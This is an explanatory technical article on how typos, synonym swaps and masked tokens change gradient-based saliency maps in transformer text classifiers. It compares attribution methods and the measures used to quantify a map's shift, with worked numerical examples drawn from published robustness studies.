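# How input noise changes gradient-based saliency explanations in transformer language models

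## What is a saliency map, and what counts as noise in text?

A saliency map gives each word in a text a score that estimates how much a language model's output depends on that word. The maps discussed here are computed from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as the model's numerical input changes. Researchers use these maps to see which parts of a text influence a model, for instance whether a hate-speech classifier reacts to the abuse in a post or to something incidental. Real text contains typing errors, odd spellings and synonyms. Small changes of this kind can alter a gradient-based map considerably, even when the model's answer stays the same.

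SST-2, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is a standard collection of film review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. One positive sentence begins "the acting, costumes, music, cinematography and sound are all astounding". In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) computed a saliency map for this sentence from a classifier that gets 94% of such sentences right, and "astounding" received the highest score. They then changed one letter to make the word "astoumding". Across the 872 sentences they misspelt this way, the predicted label changed in only about 4%, but most of the maps were very different. They guess that the misspelt word's original score spreads over the rest of the sentence.

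Interpreting a change in a saliency map is harder than measuring it. When a small change to the text changes the map, the map may be an unreliable measure of which words the model relies on. Or the model may now rely on different words, in which case an unchanged map would be wrong.

### What the model reads

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but a rare or misspelt word is often split into several, so a single typo can change both which tokens the model receives and how many. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024), a comparison of explanation methods, avoided this complication by keeping only sentences that tokenization left unchanged, but studies of typos cannot avoid it.

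The model then maps each token to an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers learned in training. Gradient methods take derivatives with respect to these numbers because words are discrete and have no derivatives of their own. For example, the model can compute an output for any point on the straight line between the embeddings of "astounding" and "amazing", though most of those points don't correspond to any word.

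A stack of transformer layers turns the embeddings into a representation of the sentence by combining information across tokens. In a classifier, a final layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit, from that representation, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The classifiers in this literature are made by fine-tuning, which adds the final layer to a model already trained on large amounts of raw text and then trains the whole model on labelled examples.

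The models are either encoders or decoders. In an encoder, each token's representation can depend on the words to its left and right. BERT, the oldest encoder here, learned mainly by predicting masked tokens. RoBERTa has a similar architecture but was trained on more data, and ELECTRA learned to detect tokens that a second, smaller network had substituted into the text. Decoders such as GPT-2 and OPT read from left to right and learned to predict the next token, so each token's representation depends only on itself and the tokens before it. A classifier built on a decoder normally uses the last token's representation, because it is the only one that can depend on the whole sentence.

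Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) tested all five of these models in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*. The versions they used are very small by present standards, ranging from 110 million parameters (BERT and ELECTRA) to 350 million (OPT).

### Five ways to compute the scores

Write $x_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th token, with entries $x_{ij}$, and $f_c(x)$ for the logit of the class $c$ whose prediction the map is to explain. The plain gradient is the set of derivatives $\partial f_c(x)/\partial x_{ij}$. That gives several hundred numbers per token, and a map needs one. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, add up their absolute values:

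$$\text{Gradient}_i = \sum_j \left| \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_{ij}} \right|$$

A high score means that a tiny change in the token's embedding would change the logit a lot. The score has no sign, so it does not indicate whether the token counts for or against the class. It is also strictly local, meaning it applies only to small changes around one input.

Input×Gradient multiplies each entry of the embedding by its derivative before summing:

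$$\text{Input×Gradient}_i = \sum_j x_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

The product can be positive or negative, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact, since each input contributes its value times its weight. For a transformer, the estimate uses the slope at the current input for the whole distance to zero, so it can be badly wrong if the slope changes along the way.

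Integrated Gradients (IG) deals with this by looking at the slope along the whole way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline input $b$ that stands for the absence of any signal, move in a straight line to the real input, and add up the gradients met on the path:

$$\text{IG}_i = \sum_j (x_{ij} - b_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, dt$$

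In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of its value. The natural baseline for images is a black picture. For text, they recommend a sequence of all-zero embeddings, though they concede that this is not a valid input to a text model. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead use the padding token that fills up short inputs as the baseline, and take 50 steps.

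IG has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f_c(x) - f_c(b)$$

The scores sum to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes this as a complete accounting of the change in output, so each score can be read as a share of that change. If a typo leaves both the logit and the baseline's output unchanged, the map's total also stays the same. But completeness does not limit how that total is divided among the words, and since scores can be negative, two maps with the same sum can look completely different.

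The mathematics alone also doesn't settle how to divide credit among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at 1 and 3 with both baselines at zero. IG credits the whole result to the first input, while the Shapley-Shubik method, from cost-sharing theory, credits each input with half. They call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective". There are proofs that several sets of axioms single out the straight-line path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

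SmoothGrad starts from a different complaint about the plain gradient, that it is jumpy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount no human could see and watched the derivatives at a single pixel change sharply, with the classification correct throughout. Their remedy is to average the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

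Here $M$ is any gradient-based map and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise of size $\sigma$, which is added to the embeddings when the input is text. The average describes a neighbourhood of the input rather than a single point. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies, but they worked with images and judged the maps by eye.

Guided Backpropagation alters the gradient computation itself. A network computes gradients by passing a signal backwards from the output, layer by layer. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. On the way back, an ordinary gradient signal gets through a ReLU if the unit's own input was positive. Under the rule in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), where the method originates, the signal must be positive as well:

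$$s_{\text{below}} = \begin{cases} s_{\text{above}} & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } s_{\text{above}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $z$ the unit's input and $s$ the backward signal. The aim was to show only what raises the output, and the paper is open about the price: the result is no longer a true gradient. Its setting was image networks full of ReLUs. Of the five language models above, only OPT uses them in its transformer layers; the other four use a smooth relative called GELU, so the rule taken literally has little to act on there.

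The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, from Sundararajan and colleagues, illustrates the differences. It rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays flat. Here $x$ could represent the amount of praise in a review and $f$ the classifier's score for "positive", which stops rising once there is enough praise. Sundararajan and colleagues use the point $x = 2$ to show how the gradient fails; the other entries follow from the formulas.

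| Method | Score at x = 0.5 | Score at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad of the plain gradient, σ = 1, many copies | about 0.69 | about 0.16 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| *Actual change in f from x = 0* | *0.5* | *1* |

At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient is zero even though $x$ alone determines the output. IG is correct in both columns, as completeness guarantees for a function of one variable. SmoothGrad gives a nonzero value at $x = 2$ only because some of its noisy copies of the input fall where the function slopes. Guided Backpropagation gives zero everywhere because the only path from $x$ to the output passes through a ReLU whose activation lowers the output, and the method discards the negative gradients that reach a ReLU.

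The methods can therefore disagree even when the input has no typos. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) gives the example of a transformer that continues "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe" with "are". The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and IG each distribute importance differently for that prediction.

### Kinds of noise

Marjanović and colleagues apply seven kinds of noise to one review sentence, "an artful intelligent film that stays within the confines of a well-established genre". These include most of the kinds researchers have tried.

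| Noise | What happens to the word | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character insertion | gains a random character | "artful" → "artfuVl" |
| Character swap | has one character replaced at random | "well-established" → "Pell-established" |
| Keyboard slip | has one character replaced by a nearby key | "intelligent" → "intelligegt" |
| Leetspeak | turns into look-alike digits and symbols | "artful" → "@r7ful" |
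| Synonym | gives way to a related word | "intelligent" → "sound" |
| MASK | gives way to the blank from BERT's pretraining | "an MASK MASK film" |
| UNK | gives way to the token for unknown strings | "an UNK UNK film" |

The noise level, α, is the share of words altered. For example, altering three words in a thirteen-word sentence gives an α of about 0.23.

"Swap" here means substitution, whereas Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, use "swapping" for two neighbouring letters that change places, as in "lnaguage". "Synonym" replacements can change the meaning of a text, and when they do, a changed saliency map is not evidence against the map. For example, the replacement procedure of Marjanović and colleagues turns "artful" into a misspelt "disingenuous", which is a possible sense of the word but close to the opposite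 of what the reviewer meant. Atmakuri and colleagues had the same problem with WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, which turned "last year's taxes" into "endure year's taxes". They switched to word embeddings trained to keep opposites apart.

A human reader can easily recover "intelligent" from the typo "intelligegt", but not when the whole word is replaced with MASK or UNK. A model that had relied on the word must then rely on something else or guess. The replacement token may also be more unfamiliar to some models than to others, since BERT saw many mask tokens in pretraining while GPT-2 and OPT saw none.

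A second distinction is whether edits are chosen at random or by a search. Moradi and Samwald choose words at random and apply ordinary errors to them, to imitate the text that a deployed system would meet. For each important word, Sinha and colleagues try up to 50 words with similar meanings, discard any that change the predicted label, and keep the one that changes the saliency map most. This kind of search estimates the worst case but gives little evidence of how often ordinary typing errors would change the map as much. For that reason, Ivankay and colleagues ran their own search alongside a control that picks both the word and its synonym at random.

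Some designs fall in between. Atmakuri and colleagues use an ordinary typo, "astoumding", but place it in the word with the highest score, where it is likely to matter most. Marjanović and colleagues choose which words to replace at random, by what human annotators marked as important, or by the model's gradients, but they do not search for the replacement that shifts the map.

Noise in text also differs from noise added to embeddings. SmoothGrad adds noise to embeddings as part of its method. This noise can be arbitrarily small, and it moves the input to nearby points that mostly correspond to no token. Atmakuri and colleagues note that attacks that perturb embeddings can also produce vectors that don't translate back into any word. A typo can't be made arbitrarily small, because it replaces one embedding with one or more others from a finite set, and these may be far from the original even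 when the spellings are similar. A saliency map that is stable under small embedding noise may therefore still change sharply after a typo.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Researchers in this field judge a saliency map by whether it is plausible, meaning that it agrees with human judgement about which words matter, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used. Marjanović and colleagues measure plausibility by comparing maps with the words that annotators marked. Plausibility is much easier to check than faithfulness, because people can say which words they would rely on, while the model's workings are still in dispute.

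A saliency map can be faithful to the model without looking plausible to a person, and it can look plausible without being faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to sort questions by the type of answer wanted. For the question "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", which wants a yes or a no, any annotator would mark "did" as the reason. IG showed that the network was also using "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions, presumably because of some accident in the training data. If that is right, a map that highlights "charles" is faithful even though it looks absurd, while a sensible-looking map with all its weight on "did" would hide a fault that a developer needs to know about.

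It is easy to confuse a word's importance to a reader with its importance to the model. Atmakuri and colleagues give a classifier the sentence "I am not unhappy", which it correctly labels positive, and object that IG gives "not" very little weight although the word is important. The word is certainly important to a reader, but establishing whether it was important to the model would require a test, such as deleting "not" and measuring how the logit changes.

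Faithfulness is hard to test directly, so Ding and Koehn test whether a saliency map stays the same when the input changes in ways that shouldn't affect how the model makes its prediction. For example, if a model continues "The nun bought the son a gift because" with "she", replacing "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy" should not change the pattern of scores. They built their sentences from templates so that it would be reasonable to assume the model makes both predictions in the same way. That is much less clear when the change is a typo in a film review, even if the model's answer stays the same.

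## How is a shift measured when the words themselves have changed?

To measure how far an edit moves a saliency map, a researcher alters the text, computes a new map, merges the token scores into one score per word, matches each word with its counterpart in the original, and compares the two lists of scores. Images need no merging or matching, because a slightly altered picture still has the same pixels in the same places. In text, the choices made in these two steps can change the result, as can the choice of similarity measure.

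### Merging tokens into words

Getting one score per word means merging scores first across the entries of each token's embedding and then across the tokens of each word. *Inseq* (2023), which describes a toolkit for explaining text-generating models, calls this merging "fundamental but often overlooked". For the first step, *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, with the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which discards the signs. Typos complicate the second step.

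Suppose "astounding" is a single token with a score of 0.60, and the other four words of a short sentence score 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00. The typo "astoumding" splits into three tokens that score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and nothing else changes. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any such split. The third column gives the Pearson correlation (defined below) between the old and new maps, where 1 means perfect agreement.

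| Merging rule | Score of "astoumding" | Correlation with the old map | Still the top word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.60 | 1.00 | yes |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.92 | yes |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.75 | no |

The same token scores can show no shift or a new most important word, depending on the rule for combining them into word scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) takes the sum of a word's token scores, and *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum. *More Than Words* (2021) takes the mean, for instance over "ai", "lm" and "ents", the three pieces of "ailments".

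The right rule depends on what the scores mean. IG divides a fixed total among the tokens, so the sum is the natural choice. *Explaining News Bias Detection* gives the same reason for summing SHAP values, which estimate each token's contribution from the model's outputs when parts of the input are hidden. The sum is less suitable for the plain gradient, where the scores are absolute values and their total has no particular meaning. If each of the three pieces scored 0.60, the sum would be 1.80, and the word would look three times as important only because the tokenizer had split it. The maximum can be misleading when scores are signed. Two pieces that score 0.5 and −0.4 add up to only 0.1, but their maximum is 0.5.

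Marjanović and colleagues use the mean of a word's token scores. They tried several rules on a sample of texts and kept the one that ranked stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of") lowest. This tests plausibility, since it assumes that the model doesn't rely on stopwords. Atmakuri and colleagues also describe averaging token scores when they explain how they delete words. If they did the same for misspellings, the misspelt word's score may not have spread to other words, as they guess it did. Averaging would lower the score of a word that splits into more tokens, even if those tokens' scores still added up to the original.

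There is little evidence on how much the merging rule matters in practice. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend with the sum and the maximum, but it merged all the tokens in each worked example in a prompt. It did not compare maps in which the same word has one token before an edit and three after.

### Matching the words and choosing the class

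Replacing one word with another keeps the number of words the same, so a researcher can compare the scores position by position. Synonyms of more than one word would break this alignment, so Marjanović and colleagues join them with hyphens.

Deletions have no such remedy. Suppose five words have scores of 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60, and deleting the first leaves the other four scores unchanged. If we match each remaining word with itself, the maps agree perfectly. If we match by position instead and fill the empty place at the end with a zero, we compare each word's score with its neighbour's, and the cosine similarity (also defined below) falls to 0.41. By the cut-offs common in this field, that is a large shift, although none of the remaining words' scores has changed. Atmakuri and colleagues, who delete the words with the lowest scores, do not state how they line up the two lists.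 One could also keep the deleted word in the new list with a score of zero. This barely affects the comparison if the word was unimportant, but if it was important, the comparison will show a large shift whatever happens to the other words.

A map also explains the score of one class, and an edit can change which class the model predicts. The researcher must then decide whether the new map should explain the old class or the new one. Consider a two-class classifier in which one logit is always the negative of the other. Suppose a typo changes the prediction for a review from barely positive to barely negative and changes almost nothing else. The new IG map for "positive" then correlates almost perfectly with the old map, while the new map for "negative" has every sign reversed and a correlation close to −1. The plain gradient avoids the problem here because its scores have no sign.

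When noise changes the prediction, it can be reasonable to compute the new map for either the old class or the new one. Keeping the old class shows how the evidence for that class has changed, while switching to the new class shows what a user of the system would see, since most studies explain the top prediction. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* also tries a third option, the gradient of the model's error on the correct label, which doesn't depend on the prediction. Atmakuri and colleagues avoid the choice by counting only edits that preserve the prediction. This makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the edits that affected the model most. Marjanović and colleagues measure map stability as the average Pearson correlation between the maps at noise levels of 0 and 0.05, and their definition doesn't require the prediction to stay the same.

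### Comparing two lists of scores

Write $a_i$ for the old score of word $i$, $b_i$ for its new score, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for the average scores of the two maps. The Pearson correlation measures whether words that score above average in one map also do so in the other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. Cosine similarity uses the same formula without subtracting the averages. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no two words tie, it equals $1 - 6\sum_i d_i^2 / \big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $d_i$ is the number of places word $i$ has moved and $n$ is the number of words. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring words the two maps have in common. The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single word's score.

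Suppose an edit changes the word scores (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.00) to (0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05).

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.10 / √(0.235 × 0.085) | 0.71 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) | 0.90 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.30 / √(0.435 × 0.285) | 0.85 |
| Top-1 overlap | a different word leads | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | the same two words lead | 1 |
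| L∞ distance | 0.60 − 0.30 | 0.30 |

Spearman correlation is high because only the two highest-ranked words have swapped places, but top-1 overlap is zero because a different word now ranks first. Which measure matters more depends on how people use the map. Top-1 overlap matters to someone looking for the single most important word. Spearman correlation can also be misleadingly low. A long review contains dozens of words with scores close to zero, and the correlation drops if these change order among themselves, even though the change wouldn't matter to a reader.

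Doubling every score in a map changes none of these measures except the L∞ distance, even though the model has become twice as sensitive to every word. Cosine similarity can't fall below zero when all scores are positive. Reversing the order of the original five scores gives a Pearson correlation of −0.70 but a cosine similarity of 0.08. A cosine of 0.4 between two plain-gradient maps may therefore mean less agreement than the same figure for two IG maps, whose scores can be negative. The L∞ distance reflects the word whose score has changed most, though Atmakuri and colleagues describe it as focusing on the most important word.

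### How thresholds and measures change the verdict

Studies that search for damaging edits often report a success rate, the share of texts whose map stability falls below a threshold the researchers choose. Atmakuri and colleagues report a success rate of 86% for their 872 misspelt sentences. They also report that about 770 sentences (88%) had a cosine similarity below 0.6, and that 705 (81%) had one below 0.5 while staying close to the original in meaning. Most of the similarities were around 0.4, so with a threshold of 0.3 the success rate would probably have been below half.

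The most direct evidence on the choice of measure comes from *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025), which studies explanations from LIME rather than gradients. LIME feeds the model many variations of a text and fits a simple model to the results. Burger and colleagues treat each explanation as a list of words ranked by importance. In one patient's description of symptoms, they changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". "Heartburn" stayed at the top of the list, and "eat" and "choking" swapped places. They then scored the similarity of the two explanations with nine measures, and the scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.90.

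The lowest value came from a measure the paper calls Kendall's tau. The paper describes it as counting the pairs of words whose order has flipped, but the printed formula counts the positions at which the two lists hold different words, so a single new word at the top pushes every other word down a place and reduces the similarity to zero. This may explain why almost every attack counted as successful under this measure.

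They also ran 50 searches for damaging edits for each combination of measure and threshold, counting a search as successful if the similarity fell below the threshold. On the symptom descriptions, with a threshold of 50%, the success rate was 100% with their version of Kendall's tau, 98% with the Jaccard index (the share of all listed words that appear in both lists), 24% with a version of rank-biased overlap, and 2% with a weighted Jaccard index. Rank-biased overlap compares the top word, the top two, the top three and so on, and gives the first comparisons the most weight. The threshold mattered as much as the measure. On a set of short tweets, the success rates with the Jaccard index were 2%, 24%, 88% and 100% at thresholds of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%.

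Each measure guided its own search, so these rates come from different sets of edited texts. Burger and colleagues also rescored the successful attacks with partial credit for synonyms, so that "puked" no longer counted as a completely new word. At the 50% threshold on the symptom descriptions, the rate for the Jaccard index fell from 98% to 8%, while the rate for the same version of rank-biased overlap stayed at 24%. Much of the apparent instability under the Jaccard index therefore came from counting the word substitutions themselves as changes in the explanation. Measures that match the old word with its replacement by position don't have this problem.

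The exact rates probably do not apply to gradient methods. LIME samples its variations at random, so two runs on the same text can differ. A gradient method gives the same map every time for a fixed model and text, unless it adds noise as SmoothGrad does. The warning about measures still applies to any explanation that ranks words.

### Dividing by the size of the edit

So far, a map that changes after a barely noticeable edit gets the same score as one that changes just as much after the text has turned into nonsense. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, object to this and divide the change in the map by the change in the text:

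$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s \in N(s)} \frac{d\big(A(\tilde s), A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde s, s)}$$

Here $s$ is the original text, $A(s)$ is its map, and $N(s)$ is the set of texts close to $s$. The measure includes only texts $\tilde s$ that the model assigns to the same class as $s$, and both maps explain that class. The distance between maps is $d = (1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation, so it runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. In the worked example it is about 0.15. A high $k(s)$ means that some small edit changes the map a lot. Averaging $k(s)$ over a dataset gives one number for each combination of model and saliency method. The measure is based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's value and the change in its input. Nobody can check every permitted edit, so Ivankay and colleagues estimate the maximum with a search.

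They propose three ways to measure the change in the text:

- **Semantic distance.** A sentence encoder, which is a network that turns a whole text into one vector, processes both versions. The distance is $(1 - \cos)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
- **Perplexity.** This measures how badly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text, so odd wording raises it. The distance is the relative increase over the original.
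- **Grammar.** This is the number of additional errors that LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, finds in the altered text.

They report the grammar count separately and compute $k$ from the other two measures. In one of their examples, a news item says Intel is about to "introduce a chip". A fluent altered version says "launch a specification", and a garbled one says "insert a dies". Both move the map about equally far, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.28. The fluent version has a semantic similarity of 0.98 to the original and the garbled one 0.91, so $k$ is 20 for the fluent version and 4 (0.36 divided by 0.09) for the garbled one.

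This ranking seems right, but $k$ is sensitive to rounding because it involves dividing by a very small number. A similarity that rounds to 0.98 can be anything from 0.975 to 0.985, and over that range $k$ for the fluent version runs from about 15 to 24. The encoder can also miss a change of meaning. Another example is a sports story about the Patriots' winning streak and Ben Roethlisberger, Pittsburgh's quarterback. The edit changes "ben vs. the streak" to "ben vs. the steelers", which sets him against his own team. The semantic similarity is still 0.97, and $k$ is 14.9, which counts as strong evidence of instability even though the meaning has changed.

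Perplexity has different weaknesses. An edit that makes a sentence more predictable gives a negative distance, which makes the ratio meaningless. Ivankay and colleagues only replace whole words. Typos would be harder to handle, because one that a reader hardly notices can raise perplexity sharply, so $k$ would be low and the map would look stable.

### Dividing by the change in the model

A faithful saliency map has to change when the model reaches its answer in a different way. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, illustrate this with a small network that separates two rings of points. When they moved some points slightly, the network still classified all of them correctly, but its internal representations of some moved points were now close to those of the other class. A measure that uses only the input and the predicted class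 would count any change in the map at those points as a fault.

Their relative stability measures therefore all divide the percentage change in the map, but by different quantities. Relative input stability divides by the percentage change in the input, relative representation stability by the percentage change in a hidden layer, and relative output stability by the absolute change in the logits. Each measure is the largest such ratio over small edits that preserve the prediction, so higher values mean less stable maps, as with $k(s)$.

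Agarwal and colleagues tested the measures on records of loan applicants, defendants and incomes, using logistic regression and networks with one hidden layer. On the representation and output versions, SmoothGrad was the most stable of the methods they compared. This does not show that SmoothGrad would be the most stable for a transformer that reads text, but the measures can be applied there, and the same two versions suit typos rather well. The input version is awkward because a typo can change the number of tokens, and one can't subtract a list of twelve embeddings from a list of ten. The representation that feeds a classifier's final layer has the same size however many tokens there are, and so do the logits.

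Agarwal and colleagues compute the numerator by dividing each word's change by its original score, so unimportant words would dominate the result. In the worked example, the top word's fall from 0.60 to 0.30 is a change of 50%, while the fourth word's rise from 0.05 to 0.10 is a change of 100%. The fifth word started at zero, so its percentage change is undefined. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) instead divides the length of the vector of changes by the length of the original map. This gives 0.53 for the same example and is undefined only if every original score is zero.

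Their experiments on image networks also show how much the division matters. They compared two variants of IG, Blur Integrated Gradients (BIG) and Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI). IDGI was steadier on all six main networks when measured by the absolute size of the shift, but BIG was steadier on all six when measured by relative input stability. On one network, IDGI's maps shifted by only 0.010 in absolute terms, compared with 0.175 for BIG. A method that produces small scores also has small shifts, so a small absolute shift doesn't show that the pattern of scores has held.

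Relative representation stability divides the change in the saliency map by the change in the model's hidden layers, so it can still be good when a typo changes both a lot. This is useful to a developer checking whether the map follows the model. But telling a user that the explanations are stable would be misleading, since the user would see them change with every typo. Definitions of stability also differ. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes one that requires similar explanations for similar inputs, and another that requires minimal changes when unimportant features vary. Under the second definition, misspelling "astounding" doesn't test stability, because it was the most important word in its sentence.

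### Comparing different sentences

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Explanation Stability Score, which, despite its name, doesn't compare the same things as the measures above. It is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP maps of two texts with the same label, taken over all such pairs in a set. For BERT on test sentences from SST-2, the score is 0.11.

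The low score compares the maps of two different positive reviews. It would mean that a map had changed almost completely if it compared a sentence's map with that of its misspelt version. A review that praises a "gorgeous, high-spirited musical" and one that calls the acting "astounding" share none of these words, so there is little reason to expect faithful maps of the two to be similar. It is also unclear what a high similarity would mean, because cosine similarity needs a way to match the entries of the two maps. If the entries are matched by position, the third token of one review is compared with the third token of an unrelated one.

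Sakib and colleagues do edit the sentences, giving each word a 20% chance of being replaced by a WordNet synonym. The score falls from 0.1097 to 0.0945, a statistically significant difference. But both numbers are averages within a set of sentences, and neither compares a sentence with its own paraphrase. Every map could change completely without affecting the score, as long as the new maps resembled one another as much as the old ones did. A model whose maps never changed under any edit could still score close to zero because it relied on different words in different reviews.

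Their results for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, are hard to interpret for this reason. Its score on the same test sentences falls from 0.0061 to 0.0047 after paraphrasing. Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations are the least consistent of their three models and also that they are more robust to paraphrasing. The drop is small in absolute terms, but the score was already close to zero, and the relative drop is 23%, compared with 14% for BERT.

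## Why does a small edit change the gradients?

An edit changes the gradients because it moves the input to a different point in embedding space, where the model's output has a different slope. How much a saliency map changes depends on how far the edit moves the input and how quickly the slope changes along the way.

### How far an edit moves the input

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", a single token that becomes the two tokens "you" and "neg" when someone types "youneg". The model then receives the vector of a common pronoun followed by the vector of a fragment. These vectors can lie far from the vector for "young" because embeddings depend on how the training text uses a token rather than on its spelling.

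The extra token also shifts every later word by one position. The five models that Marjanović and colleagues tested all add a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so the unchanged words after the typo enter the first layer with different vectors.

Replacing a word with a synonym usually changes its embedding less, because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that this is why synonyms affect models and saliency maps so little, but they didn't measure it. Words with similar embeddings don't always have similar meanings, since "good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts.

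The effect of inserting MASK or UNK depends heavily on the model's training. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain no MASK tokens, so a classifier built on BERT was trained on them only during pretraining. ELECTRA's main network rarely received them even then, because a smaller network had already filled the blanks. RoBERTa's tokenizer can break any string into bytes, so it almost never produces UNK. GPT-2 has no MASK token, and the usual software reuses its end-of-text marker as UNK. Marjanović and colleagues found that RoBERTa's saliency maps were less stable under UNK and ELECTRA's under MASK. Their training histories plausibly explain this, since each edit inserts a vector that the model has rarely processed.

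### What the layers do with the change

Inside each layer, attention computes a score for every token that a given token can draw on. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one, which are used to take a weighted average of information from those tokens. Changing one token can therefore alter the weights on all the others. The same weights scale the signal that travels backwards during the gradient calculation, so a word that receives less attention will often have a smaller gradient too.

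In a decoder, a typo doesn't change the representations of the words before it, because those words can't attend to later tokens. Their saliency scores can still change, because the gradient reaches them through later tokens, whose representations have changed.

Later layers can undo some of the damage. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", using only definitions that each model got right without typos. They inserted a random letter or digit into the token with the largest gradient. Google's Gemma 2 decoders still answered 86% correctly with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion.

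They also looked for neurons, the individual units inside a layer, that respond to typos. To separate the effect of the misspelling from that of the token split, they cut the correctly spelt word into the same number of tokens, as in "y" and "oung", and kept the neurons that were most active for the typo relative to both the split and unsplit correct word. Switching off the top 0.5% reduced the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on misspelt definitions from 86% to 73%. But this also reduced accuracy on clean definitions from 100% to 84%, so these neurons are hardly specific to typos.

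For saliency maps, this suggests that a model can reach the same answer through different neurons, and the gradients then change to reflect those neurons. Comparing the maps for "young", the control "y/oung" and "youneg" would show how much of a shift comes from splitting the word alone.

### The first-order shift

Write $x$ for all the embeddings joined into one long vector, $f$ for the logit and $\delta$ for the change that an edit makes to $x$. If $\delta$ is small, the new gradient is roughly

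$$\nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H(x)\,\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}$$

*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses this approximation to explain why saliency maps of images change so easily. The Hessian matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, and each entry measures how fast the gradient for one input changes as another input changes. In a linear model every entry is zero, so no edit changes the gradient.

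The gradient of an unedited word changes only through the entries that link it to the edited word. If a model simply added up a separate contribution from each word, those entries would be zero, and a typo could change only the misspelt word's gradient. Transformers are not additive, because attention by itself makes the effect of one word depend on the others.

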